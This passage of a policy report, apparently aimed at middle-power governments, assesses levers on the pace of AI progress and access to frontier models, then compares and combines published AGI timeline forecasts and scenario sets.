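*Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares such measures with American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s, which failed because anyone could copy the software. That comparison fits open-weight models, but a closed model runs on its developer's servers, so a government can cut off foreign users within hours. The paper also warns that China could restrict its companies' future models.

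Washington can also put pressure on the supply of Chinese models. Semafor's *US says China’s Moonshot stole from Anthropic* reports that the White House accused Moonshot of improperly using Nvidia chips and Fable to build Kimi K3, then threatened sanctions. Sanctions might deter foreign companies from paying for Moonshot's services, but weights they had already downloaded would keep working.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

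The Defense Department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in early 2026, after the company refused to let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. A federal court in California found one such designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models after delivery was a security risk. Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case.

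The dispute has not visibly slowed the company, whose revenue has kept growing fast. But it matters to other countries because if a developer's continuing control over its model is a risk to the Pentagon, it is at least as great a risk to a foreign defence ministry, which has less influence over the developer and no power over the government that regulates it.

### Calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026).

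The plan has three parts. Frontier companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what other companies did. Companies in democratic countries would coordinate their pace, with exemptions from competition law if needed. Democratic governments would then seek agreement with China and other authoritarian states. *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* (Singh, 2026) reports that the talks could include a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself.

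Two of Amodei's main rivals, OpenAI's Sam Altman and xAI's Elon Musk, agreed with him within hours, and Altman promised to admit evaluators too. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to help control the pace of AI development, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). The heads of Google DeepMind and Microsoft also favoured slowing down, each with a different plan.

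President Trump rejected the CEOs' call for an AI slowdown within two days. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) sums up his answer as "Whoever wins with AI wins." Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that rushing to regulate AI would lose the race against China (TecnoAndroid, *Donald Trump frena i CEO*).

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also opposed a slowdown. Infobae's *El jefe de Nvidia rechazó frenar la IA con Trump en altavoz* (2026) points out that every month of delay in training also delays purchases of Nvidia's chips by a month. Other critics suspected Amodei's motives. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya called the plan a power play that threatened open-source developers.

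Later that month, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed two pages of voluntary principles at the White House. TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, Amodei sotto pressione alla Casa Bianca sui rischi IA* reports that the principles call for internal oversight teams, outside auditors and an independent board committee to supervise the teams. Trump described the principles as "morally binding". They do not limit how fast anyone may improve a model. An earlier plan for an industry regulator had collapsed after Huang, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg warned Trump that it would give the leading laboratories too much power.

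The companies have since taken some steps that a slowdown would require. METR completed its study inside Anthropic, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published capability measures that could be used to set a speed limit. But both companies released stronger models in November, and METR's study found that Anthropic had sped up. Nobody outside the companies has evidence that any of them has slowed down.

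If only American companies slowed down, they would lose their lead before long. Suppose China is seven months behind and keeps its present pace. If the American companies halved their speed, China would catch up in 14 months, and the frontier would then be seven months behind where it would otherwise have been. Catching up would probably take somewhat longer, because Chinese developers learn from American models and would have less to copy. The risk of losing the lead is the main difficulty with Amodei's proposal, and only the third part, which depends on Beijing, addresses it. Tech Policy Press describes a planned dialogue on AI governance as a chance to begin.

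An enforced agreement between the two governments could have a much larger effect. Halving the pace for two years would delay progress by one year, and a complete halt would delay it for as long as the halt lasted. An agreement looks unlikely while Trump is president, but a serious AI accident could quickly change that. The heads of several leading companies have also now said publicly that they would accept a slower pace.

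### What the new Congress can do

The Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto bills until January 2029, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Until January 2029, any law that slows frontier training will therefore need either his consent or many Republican votes.

The new majority in Congress has more power to block bills than to pass them. It can refuse to override state laws, such as California's law on frontier AI safety and the similar one due to take effect in New York in 2027. These laws mostly require companies to disclose information and report incidents, so they will hardly affect the pace of AI progress. Congress can also hold hearings and attach conditions to spending. Voters' opposition to data centres makes federal help with building them less likely.

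Chip controls are the most likely subject of a new law because they have support in both parties. In early December the outgoing Congress was considering stricter controls in its annual defence bill, according to The Washington Sun's *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (2026). A law like the Remote Access Security Act would give the November rule a firmer legal basis and make it harder for a later administration to withdraw.

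### War or blockade around Taiwan

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, including Nvidia's. It also has plants in Arizona, but could not quickly replace the ones in Taiwan. Taiwan imports almost all its fuel, so a blockade could stop the plants there without damaging them.

At the growth rates used earlier, compute accounts for about 59% of the growth in effective compute on a logarithmic scale. As a rough estimate, two years without growth in compute would therefore delay progress by about 14 months. The delay would be about 19 months if the shortage also halved the rate of algorithmic progress because researchers had fewer chips for experiments.

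OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only a minority of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so the leading developers could reduce their loss by buying or renting chips that others now use. Other users, including middle powers, would then bear more of the shortage. Governments might also reserve chips for their armed forces.

If the chance of such a conflict is 1% a year, the chance of one by early 2035 is about 8%. At 3% a year, it is about 22%. These rates are illustrative, but a plan that depends on steady chip imports should account for such a conflict.

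### Effects on pace and access

The figures below are rough judgements based on the evidence and calculations above. The second column covers the best models anywhere, unless otherwise noted.

| Lever | Effect on the pace of progress | Effect on middle powers' access |
|---|---|---|
| American state support | A few per cent more computing than companies would buy anyway | Slightly better, through larger supply, but with no guarantees |
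| Chinese state support | Almost none now; could shorten China's lag in the 2030s | Better, as long as Chinese companies publish their weights |
| Chip export controls | Almost none at the frontier; Chinese releases perhaps 3 to 6 months later | Worse: open models arrive later, and about 45 countries need licences for chips |
| US limits on foreign use of models | Less than a month per episode | Much worse for short periods; the newest models may disappear for weeks |
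| Pentagon–Anthropic dispute | None visible | Little direct effect, but a warning about depending on a supplier |
| American companies halve their pace alone | About 7 months lost before China catches up | Little change, with more time to adopt existing models |
| Enforced US–Chinese agreement to halve the pace for two years | About 12 months lost | Probably worse, because enforcement might restrict open weights and chip exports |
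| New Congress, before 2029 | Probably less than 3 months lost | Mixed; stricter chip controls are the main risk |
| Two-year loss of Taiwanese chips | 14 to 19 months lost, or less if leading developers take over other users' chips | Severe shortages and high prices |

Apart from a long halt to training, none of these would reduce ten years of progress by more than about a fifth. Government support, on the narrow test used here, is very likely (perhaps 90%) to continue until January 2029. But roughly three-quarters of the time left in Leicht's decade comes after that date, under American presidents who have not yet been elected, so 75% is a more reasonable figure for the whole period.

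A middle power can reasonably expect the best American models to be on sale most of the time, but uninterrupted access is much less likely. If the chance of another order like the one in June is 10% a year, the chance of at least one by early 2035 is 57%. Any service that cannot run for three weeks without these models therefore needs a substitute prepared in advance.

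## Weigh published forecasts and their record

Published forecasts of when AI will match human experts range from 2027 to the next century. Much of this spread comes from forecasters predicting different events. The rest comes from a few real disagreements, on which past forecasts give some guidance. Since 2022, most forecasters have underestimated how fast AI's abilities would grow, and some have overestimated how fast people and governments would react.

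### What each kind of forecast is good for

Surveys show what AI researchers as a group expect. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had published in leading AI venues, surveyed in October 2023 by the research group AI Impacts. The questions have barely changed since 2016, so planners can track how opinion has changed. Most respondents have no stake in a particular answer, but they also have little reason to think hard about it, and skill at building AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting.

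Panels survey the same people repeatedly. Every month, the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It also includes "superforecasters", who have the best records at predicting world events. Some questions concern the next year or two, so the institute can check the panel's accuracy.

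Prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Metaculus work best on questions that many people care about and that will be settled soon. AI systems can now answer such questions too. One won Metaculus's seasonal cup in September 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. About a year earlier, AI did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the odds of a market crash, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. A ministry can therefore get a cheap second opinion from AI on whether Congress will tighten chip controls, but it should be warier of AI forecasts of what the ministry's own policy would achieve.

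Models with explicit parameters let readers change an assumption and see what happens. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, publishes the best-known one. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, also give a simplified version that needs only three numbers. It estimates when a leading company would rather fire all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding, a milestone they call Automated Coder:

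months to go = T × log₂((U₁ − 1) / (U₀ − 1))

U₀ is how many times faster AI makes programmers today, U₁ is the speed-up at the milestone, and T is the doubling time, in months, of the speed-up minus one. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's estimates were 2, 20 and five months. On those estimates, the speed-up minus one has to grow from 1 to 19, which is log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. That takes 21 months, so the milestone arrives in May 2028. Changing only today's speed-up, to 1.2, moves the date to May 2029, and changing only the doubling time, to 3.5 months, moves it to November 2027.

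The formula makes it easy to see which input matters most, but people still have to choose the values. The AI Futures Project also campaigns for a pause in frontier development, and forecasting an early date strengthens its case. It has published revisions that moved its forecasts both earlier and later, which is some protection against that bias.

Company leaders see unreleased models, but they also want investors, customers and recruits to expect a lot. At Davos in January 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said the industry was six to twelve months from AI that does most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Ten months later, OpenAI's agents still failed at more than half of the two- to four-hour research tasks its staff gave them, so Amodei was probably somewhat early. Such statements are useful for learning what a company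 is trying to build next, but they are weak evidence about the 2030s.

### What event the date refers to

The AI Futures Project uses two further milestones. A Superhuman AI Researcher is good enough that a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A company could have the first without the second, because AI research is one narrow kind of work. A company could reach either milestone before anyone outside it has changed how they work.

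The wording of a survey question alone can move a forecast by decades. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used two definitions of full automation. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the date was 2116. An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view on either question.

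The forecast also depends on how analysts combine the answers. Respondents gave a few probabilities for a few years, and analysts fitted curves to them and merged the curves. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) tried different methods and prefers to report a range of 2048 to 2103 for when full automation becomes feasible.

LEAP's latest forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI) depends on details that a headline can omit. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives a median date of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, the AI must be on sale, cost at most five times as much as equivalent human labour, and beat nine out of ten professionals on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The panel forecast the year when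 most of its own members would agree that such AI exists, which may be later than the year it is first available.

The 2050 date also assumes that this agreement comes before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. If it does, the experts gave a 25% chance that it comes before 2039. Multiplying the two probabilities gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, and the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. Leicht's decade ends in early 2035, so these experts gave AGI a chance of less than one in five of arriving within it.

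An earlier LEAP survey asked its expert panel what share of members would choose a "rapid" scenario as the best description of the world in 2030, and the average answer was 23%. The institute originally described this as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) repeated that description. But if every member were certain that 23% would choose the rapid scenario and 77% something slower, the average would also be 23%, though nobody would expect the rapid scenario to win. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* describes the mistake, and *Introducing LEAP* now has the corrected wording.

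Journalists also confuse the most likely year with the median, the year by which an event has a 50% chance of having happened. In April 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. They thought 2027 was the most likely year, but Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2031. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists several newspapers that later compared the old most likely year with a new median, and so overstated how far the forecasts had moved back.

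Since August 2026 the group has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically possible. To estimate what will actually happen, readers have to lower the group's probabilities to allow for a deliberate slowdown.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Several well-known forecasters moved their forecast dates much earlier in November 2026. Lifland and colleagues did so mainly because of METR's study of Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed with the direction but not the size of their change. The forecasting group Sentinel also moved its dates earlier, as Nextgov/FCW reported in *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026).

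In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gave the speed of progress in mathematics as a major reason for changing his forecast from earlier in the year, which had put superintelligence most of a decade away. The researcher Ege Erdil gave a slower forecast in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate Patel published later that month.

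In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to redesign their work around it. They don't forecast a date for human-level AI.

| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027 |
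| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Mowshowitz | Superhuman AI Researcher | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Sentinel | Superhuman AI | About 2028; previously 2031 |
| Patel | AI equal to the best AI researchers | Within a couple of years |
| Patel | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert | About 20% before 2029 |
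| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | AGI, by majority view of the panel | Median 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 50% by 2047 |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Transformation of the economy | Over decades |

Lifland and colleagues differ from Mowshowitz mainly over how much to trust a short, noisy series of measurements. Mowshowitz argues that small changes in the assumed acceleration can move the forecast date a lot, and that anyone who had listened to the companies should have expected much of what METR found. Both think AI's contribution to AI research could soon become a runaway feedback loop.

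Erdil doubts that. Someone who gives an intelligence explosion about a one-in-five chance before 2029 must expect something to hold back automated research, such as a shortage of computing for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues showed that the evidence on that point is inconclusive. This premise is the most important in the table because accepting it moves the date for expert-level AI by about a decade.

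The disagreement between Patel and Erdil depends largely on whether AI's success in mathematics will carry over to work that is harder to check. Patel expects AI research to follow mathematics, and software experiments do give fast feedback. This feedback is a much better reason to expect progress in AI research than in "every field", where METR still finds that AI has weak judgement and developers have no easy way to grade the work.

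LEAP's experts differ from the November forecasters partly because they answered earlier. Their survey closed on 11 May, before most of the year's mathematical results and before METR's study. Their definition is also stricter, since it covers cost and every non-physical occupation. Even so, their views had changed little in the nine months before the survey. Experts who took part in both surveys rated AI's expected impact by 2040 at 7.86 in the first and 8.06 in the second, on a ten-point scale where 8 stands for a technology as important as electricity.

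Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with the others less about what models can do than about how quickly those capabilities will change the world. An AI proof of a famous conjecture is barely evidence against their argument, because it doesn't change a hospital's liability rules or staffing. Stronger evidence would be AI that could redesign organisations, persuade regulators and build its own equipment. Their view can be the best guide for a planner in a health or transport ministry, even if Kokotajlo is right about 2027. It is much less reassuring for a cyber-defence agency, because attackers don't have to wait for institutions to change their rules.

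Forecasters also disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially. The AI Futures Project thinks they eventually should, because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. A physicist replied in the project's comment section that no finite system has an infinite horizon, and that AI could surpass programmers with a one-month horizon while growth stayed exponential. The project considers this view reasonable, and its model can represent it. The dispute is one reason the project no longer relies on horizons alone.

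### How the AI Futures Project changed its mind

Few groups have published their revisions this carefully. The table shows Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, which they define as AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reasons for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | – |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Errors found in the first model; evidence that AI slowed some programmers down; another researcher's arguments |
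| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Progress slower than in *AI 2027*; early results from a new model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The finished model |
| April 2026 | Mid-2029 | Mid-2033 | Faster growth in METR's time horizons; the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | New estimates from coding speed-ups and revenue |
| November 2026 | 35–65% before 2028 | 35–65% before 2028 | METR's study of Anthropic |

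Kokotajlo's median moved later by about two and a half years over nine months, then earlier by a similar amount over the next ten. Lifland's moved later by three and a half years, then earlier by perhaps six. Some of these changes came from new facts and some from corrections to the model. In April 2026, for instance, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened Kokotajlo's assumed doubling time for METR's horizons from 5.5 months to four. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the horizon an Automated Coder would need, from three years to one, simply because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

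Over a longer period, both men's forecasts have mostly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's implied median was around 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, and 2030 by the end of 2020. Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

In August 2026 the group still disagreed widely. Kokotajlo gave an 80% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive between January 2027 and April 2030. Lifland's range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Ranges like Lifland's extend so late because compute and research staff will probably grow more slowly in later decades, so if AI doesn't reach the milestone by the early 2030s, it may take a very long time.

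Three months later, METR's results implied that AI was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the boldest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration that large by November. A result this unlikely can mean that the model was wrong or that the measurement was. Suppose that METR would report such a high figure half the time if it were true, and 10% of the time if the real acceleration were smaller. A forecaster who fully trusted the model would then put the chance that the acceleration was real at only 17%:

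(0.04 × 0.5) / (0.04 × 0.5 + 0.96 × 0.1) = 0.17

Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that their model had probably been wrong, and kept only the simulated futures that matched METR's figures. The model then gave a median of February 2027 for the Superhuman AI Researcher. This was reasonable given METR's unusual access, but it makes the forecast depend heavily on one study, and METR itself would not be surprised if that study were far off.

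They checked this against simpler extrapolations. If AI's "research taste", its judgement of which ideas are worth testing, keeps improving at the recent rate, the milestone arrives between July and September 2027. Self-reported gains in staff productivity point to mid-2028, and Anthropic's figures on how much research work it has automated point to late 2027. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these calculations rely heavily on data from the same company, much of it estimated by its own staff.

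The group said it published quickly because the matter was urgent. It thought modelling errors were possible but very unlikely to undermine its main conclusions, though it reached no firm view on why its earlier model had been wrong. Forecasters normally become less certain after being surprised, but these moved from ranges of years or decades to naming a single year as likely, so a planner should add back some uncertainty.

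### Mathematics in 2026 as a test

In its September 2025 study for Google DeepMind, Epoch AI also forecast what AI would do for science by 2030. It expected AI to help mathematicians turn proof sketches into computer-checked proofs, and noted that eminent mathematicians disagreed about when AI would find results by itself. For scientific work in general, it expected tools like today's coding assistants to eventually raise productivity on tasks by 10% to 20%.

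AI went well beyond that within 14 months. In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that Alpöge found the proof with Claude. It is written so that a computer can check it line by line.

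Two of Epoch AI's staff, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman, had come closer in a 2025 Epoch podcast. They thought the most likely outcome was that by the end of the decade AI would have solved one famous problem in mathematics or physics, with people pointing it in the right direction and the AI doing most of the work. One of them would "not be that surprised" to see the Riemann hypothesis solved within five years. Apart from the date, their forecast fairly accurately describes what Alpöge and Claude did. The same organisation can hold a cautious view in a commissioned report and a bolder one elsewhere.

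Larger groups did worse. In LEAP's first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematics problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, that each carry a $1 million prize. Spread evenly over 15 years, that is about 6% a year. The most optimistic quarter of experts gave at least 81%, or about 10% a year, and the least optimistic quarter gave at most 30%, or just over 2% a year. So even the optimists had thought it unlikely that AI would do this within the first year.

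AI researchers had been even more doubtful. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median date for AI solving a problem of that kind was about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and takes part in LEAP, had given a 7% chance of AI doing so by the end of 2027. AI's solution to another prize problem, on the equations that describe flowing liquids, had already appeared in September 2026, and hundreds of less famous results followed in October.

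Todd says he was wrong because he expected AI to take longer to get from answering hard questions with known answers to making new discoveries. That gap turned out to be small in mathematics, where a computer can verify a new proof as easily as an old one. Biology and economics have no such check, so the results are a reason to forecast earlier dates for work a computer can verify, but a much weaker reason to expect AI to run a clinical trial soon.

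### Forecasts that were too slow

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress, most of all in mathematics. In a large 2022 forecasting tournament, participants predicted how well language models would do on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* finds that every group's predictions were too low. Subject experts had put the chance of the scores that models reached at between 21% and 44%, and superforecasters at between 7% and 20%. Skill at predicting elections and wars did not carry over to AI, perhaps because expecting little change usually works well in politics.

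More recently, superforecasters and experts on LEAP also underestimated AI progress. For LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competitive programming problems, the median expert predicted a top score of 14% in 2026 and 33% in 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. In spring 2026, experts predicted that the best 80% time horizon would reach 3.4 hours by December. METR published a figure of 3.1 hours before that survey ended.

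Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist knowledge and reasoning across many subjects, was meant to stay hard for longer than earlier tests. When its makers described it in January 2025, the best score was 8%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2, but that model could use tools such as web search, so the two scores are less comparable.

Todd identifies two reasons for errors like these. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster growth that began in 2024 would last, so many forecasters chose a rate between the old one and the new one. They also treated scores as if each point were equally hard to gain. When the best model's score rises from 2% to 4%, it has doubled, and if that trend continues it will soon reach 8% or 16%, far more than a forecaster would expect from counting only the two points gained.

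Models can err in the same direction even if their reasoning is sound. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computing power AGI would need and how fast the supply was growing, which gave dates centred on the 2050s. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the premises held up remarkably well but the date was about 20 years too late. Such calculations are very sensitive to growth rates. If AGI needed a trillion times as much effective compute as a starting model, getting there would take 40 years at twofold yearly growth and ten years at the 15-fold growth estimated earlier.

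### Forecasts that were too fast

*AI 2027* made enough precise predictions to grade. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. They had predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025 on a well-known test of fixing software bugs, but the best model scored 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted, though its revenue of about $20 billion a year slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion.

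That 65% depends on which measures are included and how they are averaged. Second Thoughts objected that benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average, while AI's actual help with software research, which drives the rest of the scenario, was at only 17% of the predicted level. One of the scenario's authors replied that revenue had since overtaken the forecast. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues put the overall pace at 70% to 90%. In September, Anthropic's revenue was running at around $65 billion a year, compared with the scenario's $38 billion for the largest company.

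The scenario's political predictions have held up less well than its technical ones. It predicted that China would merge its AI developers and pool their chips by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete. Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), was right about chatbots, agents and the size of training runs, but wrong about a flood of effective AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) concludes that people who forecast AI's abilities well did so by extending steady trends, a method that doesn't help predict how voters or governments will respond.

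An older Metaculus tournament fits this pattern: its forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing and the number of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures, according to a review published by Open Philanthropy. Todd adds that most forecasters, himself included, correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Company leaders have been too optimistic, though Todd thinks only slightly. Events they predicted would happen in six months tended to take six to 18 months. That record doesn't settle their bolder claim, reported by Wladawsky-Berger, that human-level AI will arrive between 2026 and 2029.

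Sceptics have been wrong too. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. AIs have since taken first, second and fifth place in the Metaculus Cup, and a July 2026 analysis found that AI forecasts as well as superforecasters. AI has not yet clearly beaten trained teams, but the prediction looks much weaker than it did.

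Some forecasts were about right, and others were too low. In 2023, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the dates that AI researchers had predicted in 2016 for 32 milestones and judged that, taken together, the predictions had been "just right". Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for the score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasts were too low for a test of computer use, at 60% against an actual 72.6%, and 20 points too low for a test of hacking.

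In that last comparison, people who expected advanced AI soon were also no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. Lifland and Erdil can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by a decade about what follows. A good one-year record is therefore a reason to trust someone's forecast for the next year, but it barely helps in choosing between forecasts for 2035.

### Combine the forecasts

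#### Align the definitions

Forecasts are easier to compare when they are all converted to the same event and date. For example, a ministry might want to know the chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2030. The conversions below are rough judgements. The first allows for a possible deliberate slowdown, and the last works back to 2030 from LEAP's 20% by 2039.

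| Forecast | Chance by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 70% |
| Sentinel | 70% |
| Patel | 60% |
| Erdil | 25% |
| LEAP experts | 5% |

The average should include only forecasts of the same event. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast, and any date for the full automation of work that allows time for adoption, belong in a separate estimate of how fast the economy will change.

#### Discount shared evidence

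The five forecasts average 46%. But the first three forecasters changed their minds within weeks of one another, read the same studies and probably influenced each other. Counting their forecasts as one, at their average of 67%, lowers the overall average to 32%.

Two forecasts are separate evidence only if one could be wrong while the other is right. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident in August when he found that estimates from time horizons, coding speed-ups and revenue all gave similar dates. But he had chosen the inputs for all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that his group may have unconsciously favoured its existing views.

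Analysts can then adjust the weights based on the forecasters' record. LEAP's experts have repeatedly underestimated the pace of technical progress, and their last AGI forecast predates the autumn's evidence. Giving them half weight raises the result to about 38%. The record gives no such reason to favour forecasters who expect the fastest change on questions about laws, public opinion or the spread of AI through an economy.

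#### Widen the range by past revisions

Forecasters sometimes revise their dates by several years. Kokotajlo moved his median by about two and a half years in nine months, and Lifland moved his by more. The AI Impacts survey's date for machines beating people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, from 2060 to 2047. A ministry should therefore treat a three-year shift in either direction over the next year as ordinary.

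If yearly revisions to a forecast are independent, they partly cancel, and their typical total grows with the square root of time. A forecast date that typically moves by three years over one year would then typically move by six years over four. Suppose the ministry's combined median is 2033. A four-year project should still make sense if, by the time it opens, that date has moved back to 2039 or forward to 2027, which would mean the AI has already arrived.

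## Build scenarios for the ten years

Serious forecasters put expert-level AI anywhere from 2027 to the 2050s, and a government has to decide on power stations, chip purchases and university places before it learns who was right. Planners usually handle this uncertainty with scenarios, which describe several possible futures in enough detail to test a plan against each. Governments and think tanks have published at least six sets of AI scenarios since mid-2025. A middle power has to add the odds of each scenario, which none of the sets gives, and an assessment of whether other countries can use the best models, which most of them barely cover.

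### What the published sets vary

The OECD's scenarios differ mainly in the speed of progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes futures in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. It defines these partly by the length of software task that AI can complete, which had been doubling every seven months in the paper's data. If progress continues, the doubling time stays the same. If it slows, each doubling takes 30% longer than the one before, and if it accelerates, each takes 10% less time. If it stalls, the length doubles once more and then stops growing.

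Hobbs and colleagues call the 10% relatively arbitrary, and calculate when the abilities in their fastest scenario, set in 2030, would arrive under other assumptions. They would arrive in 2027 if each doubling is 30% faster than the last, in 2034 if it is 3% faster, and in 2037 if there is no acceleration. Hobbs and colleagues also describe variants in which some abilities lag behind others, for example where AI remains poor at learning from experience. But they do not vary who builds the models or who may use them.

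*Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Sullivan and Feldman, 2026), an essay in *Foreign Affairs*, builds eight possible worlds from three questions: whether AI will progress towards superintelligence or level off for a long period, whether breakthroughs will be easy or hard to copy, and whether China is racing to the frontier. If superintelligence is possible, copying is hard and China is racing, the contest resembles an arms race, and Washington might consider a state-led crash programme. If AI levels off, copying is easy and China is not racing, it resembles the competition over 5G networks, in which the main aim was to get other countries to adopt one's equipment.

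Jake Sullivan was the US national security adviser until 2025, and the essay is about American strategy. Other countries appear mostly as partners or markets. A middle power could keep the first two questions and replace the third with "Will we be able to use the best models?" China's strategy would still matter, mainly because it affects whether Chinese companies keep publishing their models' weights.

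In *Advanced AI*, Özcan, Juijn and colleagues (2025) vary the speed of progress and whether development is concentrated in one actor or several. *The future of AI*, the web version from their employer, the Centre for Future Generations, gives each of the five scenarios two endings. In one ending of the plateau scenario, a last giant training run disappoints, and cheap, modest models spread widely. In the other, the run succeeds and a rival publishes the weights of a comparable model. Hackers then strip out its safeguards, and the United States, the EU and China ban the publication of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Slow progress therefore doesn't guarantee that open-weight models will remain available.

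RAND's *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025) assumes in every scenario that AGI is possible and would transform the world. Its eight scenarios differ in whether development is centralised or spread among many actors, and in whether it strengthens the United States, strengthens its rivals, weakens both, or comes to a halt.

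Canada has helped to produce a set of scenarios. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that the country's Privy Council Office co-hosted in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and company representatives. The scenarios differ in how capable AI becomes, whether people can control it and how many developers lead. They focus on security threats, so they are more useful to a defence ministry than to an economics ministry.

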